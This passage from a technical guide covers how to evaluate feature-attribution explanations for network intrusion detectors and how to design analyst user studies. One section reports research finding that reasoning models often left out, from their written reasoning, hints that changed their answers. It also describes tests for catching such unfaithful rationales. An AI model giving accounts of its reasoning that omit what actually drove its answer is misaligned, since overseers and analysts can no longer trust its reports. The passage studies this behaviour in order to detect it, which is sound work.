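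LIME, Kernel SHAP and LEMNA only need to run the detector. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, both from 2017, use the inside of a neural network. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline record $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real record $x$, and adds up how steeply the score $f$ responds to each feature on the way:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

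The two-feature detector from the SHAP example fits the formula $f(a,b)=0.1+0.4a+0.2b+0.2ab$, where $a$ (failed logins) and $b$ (data sent) run from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the alert. The slope for $a$ is $0.4+0.2b$, which averages 0.5 as $b$ rises from 0 to 1 along the path, so failed logins get a score of 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.3 for data sent. These scores equal the Shapley values here, but the two methods can differ for more complicated detectors. The slopes at the alert are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.0, although the detector's output rises by only 0.8 between the baseline and the alert.

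DeepLIFT runs the network on the record being explained and on a reference record, then passes the differences back through the layers until each input feature has a share. The shares add up to the difference between the two outputs. Using differences lets DeepLIFT credit a unit that has reached its maximum, which plain gradients can miss because the unit's slope is zero even if it contributed a lot to the score.

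DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients don't work on a random forest or a vendor's closed product, but they are very fast. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) measured average times per explanation on neural networks of 0.01 milliseconds for DeepLIFT, 0.7 for Integrated Gradients, 65 for SHAP and 92 for LIME. Like SHAP, the two fast methods depend on the choice of baseline.

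### Testing faithfulness by removing features

If an explanation names the features that produced a score, removing those features should lower it. Warnecke and colleagues define this test as

$$DA_k(x,f)=f(x\mid x_1=0,\dots,x_k=0)_c$$

where $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the $k$ highest-ranked features and $c$ is the class the detector originally chose. The lower the result, the better the explanation.

Suppose a detector scores an alert 0.95. Removing the three features the explanation ranks highest lowers the score by 0.55, to 0.40, while removing three random features lowers it by 0.05, to 0.90. The explanation therefore passes for this alert. With a threshold of 0.5, removing the top three would also have cancelled the alert. The random comparison is necessary because some detectors are so fragile that removing any three features would lower the score by 0.55, and then the first drop would not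 show that the explanation had identified the most important features.

One random draw is too few, though. A record with 15 features has 455 possible sets of three, and 235 of them include at least one of the top three features. It is better to average a hundred draws for each alert, and then average the results across a few hundred alerts.

Three features tested together can also give a good result when one of them does nothing. Removing them one at a time may show which one, but this can mislead when two features carry the same information. If the detector can use either the byte count or the packet count, removing just one may barely change the score.

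Guo and colleagues had already run a removal test on security models in 2018, along with two other tests. One copies the top features into a record of the opposite class, which should often change that record's label. The other keeps only the top features and gives the rest random values, which should leave the label unchanged.

A further version checks the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It removes many random subsets $B$ of features and calculates

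$$\text{corr}_B\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}\phi_i,\;f(x)-f(x_{\setminus B})\Bigr)$$

where $x_{\setminus B}$ is the record without the features in $B$. A correlation near 1 means that subsets with large scores really do cause large drops.

Warnecke and colleagues then used the removal test to compare a wider range of methods. Two of their four models classified Android apps, one classified PDF files and one classified source code, so none was a network detector. They removed more and more features, plotted the remaining score and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. For the PDF model, the area was 0.206 with Integrated Gradients, 0.257 with LIME, 0.405 with LEMNA and 0.565 with SHAP. They recommended Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also works backwards through the network.

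LIME beat LEMNA on all four models, although Guo and colleagues had reported that LEMNA was far more faithful than LIME, partly from tests on a PDF classifier with the same 135 features. The later study used its own version of LEMNA with three linear models instead of six, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a team shouldn't choose a method just because its inventors rated it best.

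### Sparsity, completeness, time and stability

An explanation can be faithful and still be useless because it names too many features. To measure sparsity, Warnecke and colleagues scale the feature scores to lie between −1 and 1, draw a histogram $h$ of them, and calculate the share that falls within a distance $r$ of zero:

$$MAZ(r)=\int_{-r}^{r}h(x)\,dx$$

If this share is high for a small $r$, most features have scores near zero and the analyst can ignore them. For one malicious Android app, LRP scored 14 features above 0.2, while LEMNA scored 2,048 features above 0.2. Sparsity has little value by itself, because a method that always gave the same irrelevant feature the only nonzero score would be perfectly sparse.

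Completeness has two meanings in this literature. For Warnecke and colleagues, a method is complete if it produces a usable explanation for every possible input. SHAP failed to do so for one harmless app, giving every feature a score of zero. In work on Integrated Gradients, completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline.

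The time per explanation varies enormously. LEMNA took about 10 seconds in its inventors' experiments, but about an hour for the largest app that Warnecke and colleagues tried, which had 530,000 features. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) shows that the time also depends on the detector. On 5,000 records of traffic from internet-connected devices, TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, took 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, 5.6 seconds for a single decision tree and 701 seconds for a random forest, although the three detectors were about equally accurate.

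Whether 701 seconds is a problem depends on whether the system explains only alerts or every flow. On the example network, which has a million flows and 1,099 alerts a day, explaining a day's alerts with the random forest would take about two and a half minutes, but explaining all of that day's flows would take 39 hours.

Tolay also tried explaining only some of the records. If the system explains only those it labels as attacks, it never explains an attack it missed. To cover about 95% of missed attacks, Tolay lowered the threshold for an explanation, which saved 15–23% of the work on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign records. But the figures imply that with XGBoost the system would still explain about 53% of benign records. On the example network, it would produce more than 500,000 explanations a day that nobody would read, for flows that raised no alert.

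Stability also has two forms. The simpler one is whether the same alert gets the same explanation twice. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the top $k$ features from two runs, Warnecke and colleagues calculate $\lvert T_1\cap T_2\rvert/k$. Many later studies use the Jaccard index, $\lvert T_1\cap T_2\rvert/\lvert T_1\cup T_2\rvert$, which is lower when the lists only partly overlap. Two lists of five that share four features score 0.8 on the first measure and 0.67 on the second.

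The other form is whether the explanation stays the same after a tiny change in the record. Tolay made slight changes to nine continuous features, such as the traffic rate, in 100 records. A change counted only if the label stayed the same and the detector's confidence moved by at most 0.05. The average Jaccard index for the top five features was 0.89 for the random forest, 0.87 for the decision tree and 0.78 for XGBoost. In the median case with XGBoost, one of the top five features was replaced by another. An analyst who compares two almost identical alerts from XGBoost may therefore see different reasons and look for a difference that isn't there.

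If a small change to a record makes the detector rely on different features, a faithful explanation has to change too, so this kind of instability doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. But if the explanation changes while the record and the detector stay the same, the detector's behaviour can't account for the difference.

### Agreement with what analysts know

Some researchers compare explanations with features that experts consider important. Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, at the University of Southampton, drew up a reference set $F_c$ for each type of attack $c$. They used MITRE ATT&CK and its companion D3FEND, a catalogue of defences. If $E_k$ is the set of the top $k$ features in an explanation, their two main measures are

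$$FAP=\frac{\lvert E_k\cap F_c\rvert}{\lvert E_k\rvert}\qquad FAR=\frac{\lvert E_k\cap F_c\rvert}{\lvert F_c\rvert}$$

FAP is the share of features in an explanation that experts would expect, and FAR is the share of the experts' list that the explanation covers. FAF1 combines the two. The researchers applied SHAP to three detectors trained on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of simulated attacks. With five features shown, FAP was 0.30 for a plain neural network, 0.17 for a more elaborate one and 0.09 for a random forest. Even the plain neural network's explanations therefore contained, on average, only about 1.5 expected features out of five.

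With 40 features shown, FAR rose to between 0.63 and 0.82. CICIDS2017 has nearly 80 features, so 40 random ones would cover about half of any list, which makes these scores less impressive than they look. Infiltration and bot attacks scored zero however many features the explanation included, because their reference sets were empty. Reporting no score for them would have been fairer.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) used 60 days of alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology, collected in early 2022 and labelled by people as important or irrelevant. They trained an LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences, on equal numbers of each, and it misclassified only 15 of 4,000 test cases. They then explained 2,000 cases with four methods and compared the results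 with five features that the SOC's analysts had named.

| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Entropy | Overlap with analysts' five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 2.26 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 3.03 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 2.47 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 2.17 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT did best on most measures. On average, its top five features included 3.4 of the analysts' features, while five random picks from the roughly 40 inputs would include fewer than one. Even the faithfulness measures within this one study rank the methods differently. On monotonicity, which measures how the output responds as features are restored in order of importance, Integrated Gradients comes second and LIME last. The correlation reverses those two positions.

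Entropy measures how widely the scores are spread across features. If the values use natural logarithms, they correspond to an even spread over about 9 features for Integrated Gradients and 21 for LIME, which is a lot to read during triage.

Two of the other results need caution. DeepLIFT's explanations changed by only 0.0008 when the input changed slightly, compared with 0.36 for LIME, but the formula doesn't adjust for the size of the scores, so a method with smaller scores looks steadier. The share of DeepLIFT's total score that fell on the analysts' features averaged 0.78, with a standard deviation of 25. A real share can't vary that much, but this formula divides by a sum of positive and negative scores, which can come close to zero.

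Kalakoti and colleagues treat the overlap between the explanations and the analysts' features as validation of the explanations. The overlap is good evidence that the LSTM learned sensible features, but weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. If a detector relies on an irrelevant feature, a faithful explanation will include that feature and score badly, while an unfaithful one could score well by listing the features experts expect. After a low score, the maintainer should run a removal test. If the explanation passes, the problem is probably in the detector or the analysts' list.

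### When a method runs the detector on impossible traffic

Some of the altered records that LIME and SHAP create describe impossible traffic. For example, a copy of the VPN transfer may have its protocol changed to UDP but keep its flags value of 27, even though only TCP has those flags. Another copy may have an average packet length higher than its maximum packet length. Integrated Gradients can pass through records that are 40% TCP, and the all-zero baseline has no protocol.

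The detector scores these records even though its training data contained nothing like them, so the scores are more or less arbitrary, depending on how the model happens to extrapolate. The explanation then depends partly on those arbitrary scores. El-Mahmoud and colleagues call this domain blindness.

They write down rules of four kinds. Some limit the values of a field (a duration can't be negative), some set an order (maximum ≥ average ≥ minimum), some depend on the protocol (no TCP flags outside TCP), and some define one field through others (range = maximum − minimum). The set $\mathcal{V}$ contains all records that obey every rule. Their theorem concerns two detectors, $f$ and $g$, that give identical answers to everything an explanation method $E$ could ask about records in $\mathcal{V}$. If $Q$ is the set of records the method actually uses while explaining $x$ with random seed $\omega$,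 then

$$Q_E(f,x;\omega)\subseteq\mathcal{V}\;\Rightarrow\;E(f,x;\omega)=E(g,x;\omega)$$

The proof is by induction on the queries. The first query depends only on $x$ and the seed, so it is the same for both detectors. It lies in $\mathcal{V}$, so both give the same answer. The second query depends only on what came before, so it is also the same, and the same reasoning applies to every later query. The converse is more worrying, because if an answer about one impossible record can change the explanation, then two sets of answers can match on all possible traffic and still produce different explanations. Two versions of the VPN detector might score every real session alike, while LIME attributes the score to the logins in one and to the hour in the other.

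Two models count as giving identical answers only if they agree on everything the explanation method uses. For example, suppose valid records always have $v=0$. The functions $f(u,v)=0$ and $g(u,v)=v$ then agree on every valid record, but their slopes differ, so Integrated Gradients can give different explanations for them.

The guarantee can be weak even if a method avoids most impossible records. The chance that the two explanations differ is at most the chance that a run queries at least one impossible record. If LIME uses 500 variants and each has an independent 1% chance of being impossible, 99.3% of runs contain at least one, so the explanations could differ in up to 99.3% of runs. The theorem also guarantees only consistency, so a method that ignored the detector and always gave the hour as the reason would satisfy it.

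The researchers tested how much this matters in practice by comparing standard and protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on four public datasets, using a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost as detectors. Protocol-aware LIME draws discrete values from real training records with the same protocol, then repairs any record that breaks a rule before running the detector. The protocol-aware versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT replace the all-zero baseline with a real record near the decision threshold. Only the protocol-aware versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP repair every record they create, so the theorem doesn't cover all the versions tested. The researchers also didn't count how often the standard methods broke the rules.

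#### Perfect repeatability that disappeared

Standard LIME picked the same top features on every run in six of 12 settings, for a Jaccard index of 1.0. In those six settings, protocol-aware LIME scored 0.48, 0.39, 0.69, 0.86, 0.43 and 0.60, an average of 0.575. Two lists of five features score 0.43 if they share three features and 0.67 if they share four.

All six settings came from two of the datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. On the other two datasets, standard LIME averaged 0.31 and the protocol-aware version 0.58. So protocol-aware LIME was about equally repeatable on all four, while standard LIME was either perfect or poor. A perfect score is odd for a method that samples at random. Perhaps the detectors returned nearly the same output for every unrealistic variant, or the runs shared a random seed. The study lacks the records needed to tell. A team that gets a perfect score from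 LIME should look for the reason before trusting the score.

#### A different ranking

For the neural network, SHAP had the highest average faithfulness among the standard versions (0.63), followed by Integrated Gradients (0.57), DeepLIFT (0.51) and LIME (0.28). Among the protocol-aware versions, the order was SHAP (0.62), DeepLIFT (0.54), Integrated Gradients (0.43) and LIME (−0.07). The correlation for LIME changed sign in five of its 12 comparisons, going from positive to negative in four of them.

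The protocol-aware version of LIME may have done poorly on the faithfulness test because the test replaces features with their average values, which can create impossible records. The new version may still describe the detector well on real traffic, or it may simply be a worse description. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that the problem of impossible records applies to such tests too, but they didn't repeat their test with valid replacements, so we don't know which explanation is right.

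Put beside the earlier studies, their results make it hard to recommend any method in general:

| Study | What it explained | Order from most to least faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Four malware and vulnerability models | Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME, plain gradients, LEMNA, SHAP |
| Kalakoti and colleagues | LSTM for SOC alerts | DeepLIFT, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients |
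| El-Mahmoud and colleagues, standard versions | Neural network on four traffic datasets | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME |

SHAP ranked last in one study and first in another. The studies used different versions of SHAP, different detectors and different tests, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting rankings.

#### Weak agreement

The researchers also compared configurations, each a detector combined with an explanation method, in 66 pairs on 10,000 records per dataset. The average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, where 1 means the same order of features. The Jaccard index for the top five features was between 0.17 and 0.32, so two lists typically shared about two features. LIME and SHAP on the same neural network had a slightly negative correlation (−0.14) on NSL-KDD.

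Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because many pairs involve different detectors, which may rely on different features. Protocol-aware configurations agreed with each other more than standard ones did (0.37 versus 0.22 on average). Part of that gain probably comes from shared settings, such as the baseline, which can make two methods agree even when both are wrong. For example, protocol-aware DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients use the same kind of baseline, and their correlation exceeded 0.9 on three datasets.

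The protocol-aware versions are slower. LIME's takes about 1.7 seconds per explanation, which is acceptable for 1,099 alerts a day. The bigger obstacle is that the researchers didn't publish the exact rules, random seeds or value of $k$, so another team can use the idea but can't reproduce the numbers.

### Written rationales need their own test

Even if a SHAP chart passes every test above, a language model can still turn it into a misleading paragraph. The paragraph might start with the guessed password because such attacks usually involve one, even if the chart ranks the hour first. Neither a readability rating nor a fact check would catch this, because the text would sound right to an analyst and every statement about the traffic could be true.

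One way to test whether the written rationale follows the chart is to change the chart but not the record. In the VPN alert, the failed logins have a score of 0.41 and the hour has 0.09. If someone swaps the two numbers and asks the language model for a new rationale, a faithful one will lead with the hour. If it still leads with the guessed password, the language model is explaining the attack from general knowledge. Another test is to remove the three features that the rationale emphasizes and compare the drop in the detector's score with the drop from removing three random features.

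When the language model is itself the detector, there may be no chart to compare its explanation with. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to exam questions and checked whether models mentioned them in their written reasoning. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old now, and the test used exam questions rather than alerts, so the percentages may not carry over.

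The design does carry over. A tester could add a line to the VPN alert saying that another tool has already rated the session malicious. If the verdict then changes from benign to malicious but the rationale mentions only the logins and the transfer, the rationale has left out the reason for the change.

### Flaws in the benchmark data

Nearly all these results come from a few public datasets, and an explanation can be completely faithful to a detector that learned the wrong thing from one of them. Warnecke and colleagues found that features unrelated to security strongly influenced predictions in all four of their tasks.

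Tolay checked the 46.8 million records of CICIoT2023 before using them and found that 55% were exact duplicates of others. A random split would put copies of the same record in both the training and the test data, so a detector could appear accurate by memorising. Removing features from a memorised record might still lower the detector's score for it, and the explanation would then pass a feature-removal test. Tolay also found 533,528 distinct records whose copies carried more than one label, including 905 labelled both benign and malicious.

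The same study found that XGBoost gave most of its importance to a feature called Number, whose median was 10 in benign records and 100 in attacks. These round values look more like a data-recording setting than a property of attacks, though the study doesn't confirm this. When Tolay retrained XGBoost without the feature, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by only 0.00002, so other features evidently carried the same information. An explanation based on Number could therefore describe the original detector accurately but not help an analyst understand traffic on another network.

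(Retraining answers a different question from the removal test. The removal test shows what the existing detector uses, while retraining shows whether a new detector could do without it.)

The mix of records is also unrealistic. Even after Tolay removed the duplicates, about 95% of the test records were attacks. Faithfulness scores averaged over such a test set mostly measure explanations of real attacks, but a Tier 1 analyst would mostly see explanations of false alarms. The Tallinn alerts are more realistic because they come from a working SOC, but they cover one university in early 2022, and half of the sampled alerts were important.

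A team can avoid much of this by testing on its own recent alerts in their natural proportions and reporting results separately for true and false alerts.

### Pass or fail checks

The cut-offs below are judgement calls, and a team can set others as long as it does so before seeing the results. A few hundred alerts are enough for most of the checks. Explanations that someone may try to manipulate need further tests.

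| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No record appears in both training and test data, and the test alerts come from the team's own network | Fix the data before testing any explanation |
| Faithfulness | Removing the top five features lowers the score at least three times as much as removing five random ones, for true and false alerts alike | Try another method or baseline |
| Valid queries | Every altered record obeys the written rules, in the explanation method and in the removal test | Repair the records and repeat the faithfulness check |
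| Dependence on the detector | The explanation changes when a copy of the detector with scrambled weights replaces the real one | Reject the method |
| Repeatability | Ten runs on the same alert share at least four of the top five features | Use more samples or a method without random sampling |
| Small changes | At least four of the top five features stay the same when the record changes slightly and the score barely moves | Find out whether the detector or the method causes the change |
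| Completeness | No alert gets an empty or all-zero explanation, including alerts with unusual values | Show "no explanation available" for those alerts |
| Sparsity | Five features account for most of the total score | Group related features, or keep the method for maintainers |
| Time | The explanation is ready when the analyst opens the alert | Calculate it in advance or choose a faster method |
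| Domain knowledge | An analyst can say why each frequent top feature might matter | Look for a flaw in the training data |
| Written rationale | The text follows when a tester swaps the scores, and every number in it matches the record | Show the feature scores without the text |

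## Designing a user study that measures decisions

An explanation that passes these checks describes the detector well, but it may not improve analysts' decisions. To find out, a team has to test analysts on cases whose correct answers it already knows. Suppose the company with the VPN alert wants to know whether SHAP attributions help its Tier 1 analysts decide whether to close or escalate an alert.

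### Three groups

The study should randomly assign participants to three groups. Everyone judges the same cases and has the same logs and reputation checks. The first group sees no output from the detector, the second sees its label and score, and the third sees the label, score and attribution.

Comparing the group that sees only the verdict with the group that gets no help shows the effect of the verdict. Comparing the group that also sees the attribution with the verdict-only group shows the effect of the explanation, which is what the company wants to know.

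Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this design with photographs of meals. Online participants judged whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage. They were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with a simulated AI's recommendation, and 74% when the recommendation came with an explanation. Without the group that saw only the recommendation, readers might have credited the explanations with the full gain of 28 percentage points, although the recommendation alone accounted for 22.

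Even a large trial can lack a group that sees verdicts without explanations. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested 167 professional analysts on e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group worked without AI. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and written reasons, in a queue that put the e-mails it considered malicious first. A third group got the same order but didn't know about the agent. This design separates the benefit of the ordering from the benefit of the verdicts and reasons together, but it can't show what the reasons added to the verdicts.

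The company could also add a group that sees each verdict with an attribution from a different alert. If those participants do as well as the ones with the correct attributions, the explanation's content isn't what helps. The extra panel may just make people slow down.

If every case in an intrusion detection study comes from the normal alert queue, even participants in the condition without AI know that the detector flagged all of them. The cases should therefore mix sessions that the detector flagged with sessions that it let through, and the detector's labels should be hidden from the group without AI.

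The company must also decide whether participants record a first judgement before they see the verdict. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, and participants did this in 20 of them. Recording a first judgement shows who changed their mind and in which direction. But it also makes people think harder, and Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which it improved participants' final decisions. In most SOCs, analysts see the score from the start. For the main comparison it is better to show everything at once, since the group without AI already shows what people decide unaided.

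### Cases and planted errors

The company's closed tickets are a good source of cases if two experienced people agree on the right decision and the cause of each alert. They also need a rule for alerts triggered by harmless activity. For example, if an employee mistyped a new password, the right decision might be to close the alert after checking the travel calendar.

Some of the detector's verdicts have to be wrong, or the study can't show whether people notice errors. A set of 12 cases might look like this:

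| | Detector says malicious | Detector says benign |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless activity | 2 | 7 |

The detector is right in nine of the 12 cases, raises two false alarms and misses one attack. The study needs both kinds of error because analysts may react to them differently. For example, an analyst who investigates every "malicious" verdict may still accept every "benign" one without checking.

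Errors that the detector really made are the best choice, because the explanation method can explain them in the usual way. Bono's agent made no errors on the 93 e-mails in the pool, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and attached reasons that suited the new ones. For instance, a malicious e-mail that imitated Microsoft 365 got the justification from a genuine Microsoft 365 message. This works for a written rationale, but an invented SHAP chart for a reversed verdict wouldn't be faithful to any detector.

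The position of the errors also matters, because an obvious mistake in the second case may make people suspicious for the rest of the session. Buçinca and colleagues put the errors at the same six positions for everyone and randomised which meals appeared there. In Bono's trial, the ordered queues always had the planted false alarm among the first five e-mails and the planted miss among the last 20, while the control group saw them at random positions. Fatigue could therefore explain a little of the difference between the groups.

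A pilot helps to find bad cases. In *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) checked the alarms in their dataset with two measures from educational testing. An alarm's difficulty index is the share of participants who judge it correctly. Its discrimination index is that share among the best 27% of participants minus the share among the worst 27%. The lowest discrimination index was −0.29, for an alarm that the worst group judged correctly more often than the best group. A case like that probably has a misleading description or is labelled with the wrong answer. But each group had only seven people, so one person's answer could change the index by 0.14.

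### Why the base rate matters

Roden and Layman built Cry Wolf, a web application for experiments on alarm triage. Its 73 alarms are for "impossible travel", where someone logs in to one account from two cities in less time than the trip between them would take. Thirty of the alarms should be escalated, and the other 43 have an innocent explanation, such as a VPN or a phone that connects through its home country. A playbook lists typical travel times and how worrying a login from each city is.

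*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports results for 51 participants, who each judged 50 alarms. Half of the alarms were false for 25 participants, and 86% were false for the other 26. The participants didn't know the false alarm rate and got no feedback.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
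| Escalations that were real attacks (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Total time (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The drop in the second row comes almost entirely from the higher share of false alarms, not from worse judgement. On average, people in the 50% group escalated 78% of the real attacks and, judging from their overall score, about 28% of the false alarms. At the same rates, someone given seven real attacks and 43 false alarms would escalate about 5.5 real attacks and 12 false alarms, so 31% of the escalations would be right. The actual figure for the 86% group was 33%, and that group escalated a slightly smaller share of its false alarms, about 23%.

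Both groups judged 50 alarms, but the 86% group took longer over each decision, averaging 21.4 seconds against 15.6 in the other group. A company that tested its explanations on a half-and-half set would therefore overestimate its analysts' precision and speed.

A realistic rate makes misses hard to measure, though. Each person in the 86% group saw only seven real attacks, so one miss lowered their score by 14 points. The groups escalated 78% and 69% of attacks on average, but with so few attacks the difference wasn't statistically significant. If 9% of alerts are real, as on the example network, 12 alerts will contain about one attack.

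The usual compromise is to include more attacks than a real queue would have. Bono used 20%, compared with about 12% in the pool, measured speed and accuracy separately for each type of e-mail, and calculated the results for other rates. Of the 12 cases above, 25% are attacks. Raising the rate is reasonable as long as it doesn't change how people work, but Cry Wolf's timings show that it can. The 2023 study also cites a phishing experiment in which people became worse at spotting malicious e-mails when 99% of all the e-mails were harmless. A few long sessions at close to the real rate would show whether the company's results still hold there.

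### What to record

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Misses | Share of real attacks that participants close |
| False alarms | Share of harmless cases that participants escalate |
| Time | Minutes per case, reported separately for attacks and harmless cases |
| Overreliance | Share of wrong verdicts that participants follow, compared with how often the group without AI makes the same mistake |
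| Underuse of correct advice | Share of correct verdicts that participants reject |
| Calibrated trust | How much more often participants follow the detector on the kinds of alert where it is more often right |
| Workload | NASA-TLX questionnaire after the session |
| Right cause | Share of cases in which participants name the actual cause |

The comparison in the overreliance row is necessary because people make some of the same mistakes as the detector even without seeing its output. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17% of such attacks.

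Overall accuracy can hide overreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so explanations did not help them catch errors. Studies should always report results separately for correct and incorrect advice.

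If participants do record a first judgement, the company can use two more precise measures, which Raees and Papangelis trace to work by Schemmer and colleagues from 2023. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{changed to the right answer}}{\text{wrong at first, advice right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong:

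$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{kept the right answer}}{\text{right at first, advice wrong}}$$

An analyst who correctly judges the VPN session harmless, but escalates it after seeing a score of 0.94, lowers the RSR. Cases where the analyst and the detector agree at the start count towards neither RSR nor RAIR, because they don't show whether the analyst relied on the advice. A study should report both measures, since an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations raised RAIR but lowered RSR. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) also uses both measures.

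Researchers often try to measure calibrated trust with a questionnaire, but a questionnaire can't really capture it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, for example, reports "trust calibration" as a score from 0 to 100 on a scale of trust in automation. A score of 80 may be too high or too low, depending on how often the system is right. A better test measures how often participants follow the detector on two kinds of alert, one of which it judges more accurately. Suppose the detector is right about 90% of VPN sessions but only 60% of file downloads. Participants who follow it in 90% of the VPN cases and 65% of the downloads have well-calibrated trust, while those who follow it in 88% and 86% don't. Participants need some way to learn that the detector's accuracy differs, such as feedback during practice, and the test needs more than 12 cases.

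NASA-TLX asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. It is quick, but it can miss effects that show up when participants are timed. The two Cry Wolf groups didn't differ significantly on any of the six ratings, even though one took 40% longer.

Analysts can reach a correct verdict without finding the cause, as those in the study by Moosmann and colleagues often did. The company can therefore ask participants to state the cause in one sentence after each decision. Someone who doesn't know which group each participant was in should mark the answers.

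Participants shouldn't think aloud during the timed cases. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud, eight preferred the type of explanation that most earlier participants had liked less. Talking probably made them study the explanations more closely.

### What opinions can't establish

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than measuring their decisions, and many studies of explainable intrusion detection stop there. Buçinca and colleagues show that choosing an explanation by such ratings can let more errors through. Their participants saw explanations that either listed the ingredients the AI had recognised or showed similar meals. Participants trusted the AI more with the lists, and 63% preferred them. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer in only 48% of cases with the lists, compared with 63% with the similar meals.

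Durojaye and Naiseh, in *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked nine experts to rate a detector with LIME explanations. Three were academics, three were machine-learning engineers with experience of Kaggle competitions, two were frequent Stack Overflow contributors, and one was a cybersecurity engineer active on GitHub. Six of the nine said the explanations made them trust the model. With so few people, the share of similar experts who would say the same could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

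Five of the nine participants rated the detector reliable by agreeing with the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time." The detector's accuracy was 99.04%, so it was wrong about once in every hundred cases, and participants should have disagreed. Agreement is a sign of too much trust, but the study counts it in the detector's favour.

Durojaye and Naiseh wanted to learn how explanations affect the detection of attacks and of the tool's errors. But the experts didn't judge any alerts, the researchers didn't plant any errors, and there was no group without explanations. Their conclusion that experts can base decisions on the system is therefore a prediction. The experts' ratings are still useful because a third of them found the explanations incomplete in places, which a designer could investigate.

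In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), Ayan, Rashid and colleagues surveyed 15 cybersecurity specialists in Bangladesh about a detector with SHAP explanations. After a personality test and a case study, the specialists rated trust, reliability and usability on five-point scales. The researchers report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 for trust, which means that specialists who gave a high rating on one trust question tended to do so on the others. A high alpha doesn't show that their trust was justified.

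Ayan and colleagues' SHAP charts may have been wrong, because incompatible software initially produced SHAP values with the wrong dimensions. They switched to other versions of SHAP, but a trust rating can't show whether the final charts were correct. They plan to add measures of behaviour in future work.

Even asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed its advice, which means it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

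### Who should take part

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, with an average of 309 participants per study. Large samples make small effects easier to detect, and studies with lay people can show how explanations change people's response to wrong advice in general. But lay people need a task they understand, such as judging meals, and most of them wouldn't understand a flow record.

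Students of computer security can triage alerts if the task supplies the knowledge they lack, as the playbook in Cry Wolf does. They are suitable participants for comparing two displays or two base rates, and many real Tier 1 analysts are also beginners. But the students' error rates probably don't carry over to an experienced team. A student may learn from an attribution that only repeats what an experienced analyst already knows.

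Only working analysts can show whether an explanation adds anything to their experience, and ideally they should work for the company whose network the study uses. The Cry Wolf study cites an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowledge of the particular network improved accuracy more than general expertise did. An excellent analyst from another company wouldn't know, for example, that the sales team is at a trade fair abroad this week, which could explain logins from that country.

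Participants also need a reason to try. Bono paid participants partly by results, with four points for each malicious e-mail they identified and one point for each harmless e-mail, because misses do more harm than false alarms. To catch people who weren't paying attention, Cry Wolf included two alarms with text stating which answer to select, and one person failed. Bono instead removed 13 people who scored below 40%. Anyone who had copied all the agent's verdicts would have scored 92%, so in the group with verdicts this rule could only remove people who had rejected a lot of good advice, which is one of the things the trial was meant to measure. Bono reports that removing them didn't affect the conclusions, but an attention check is safer.

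### How many people

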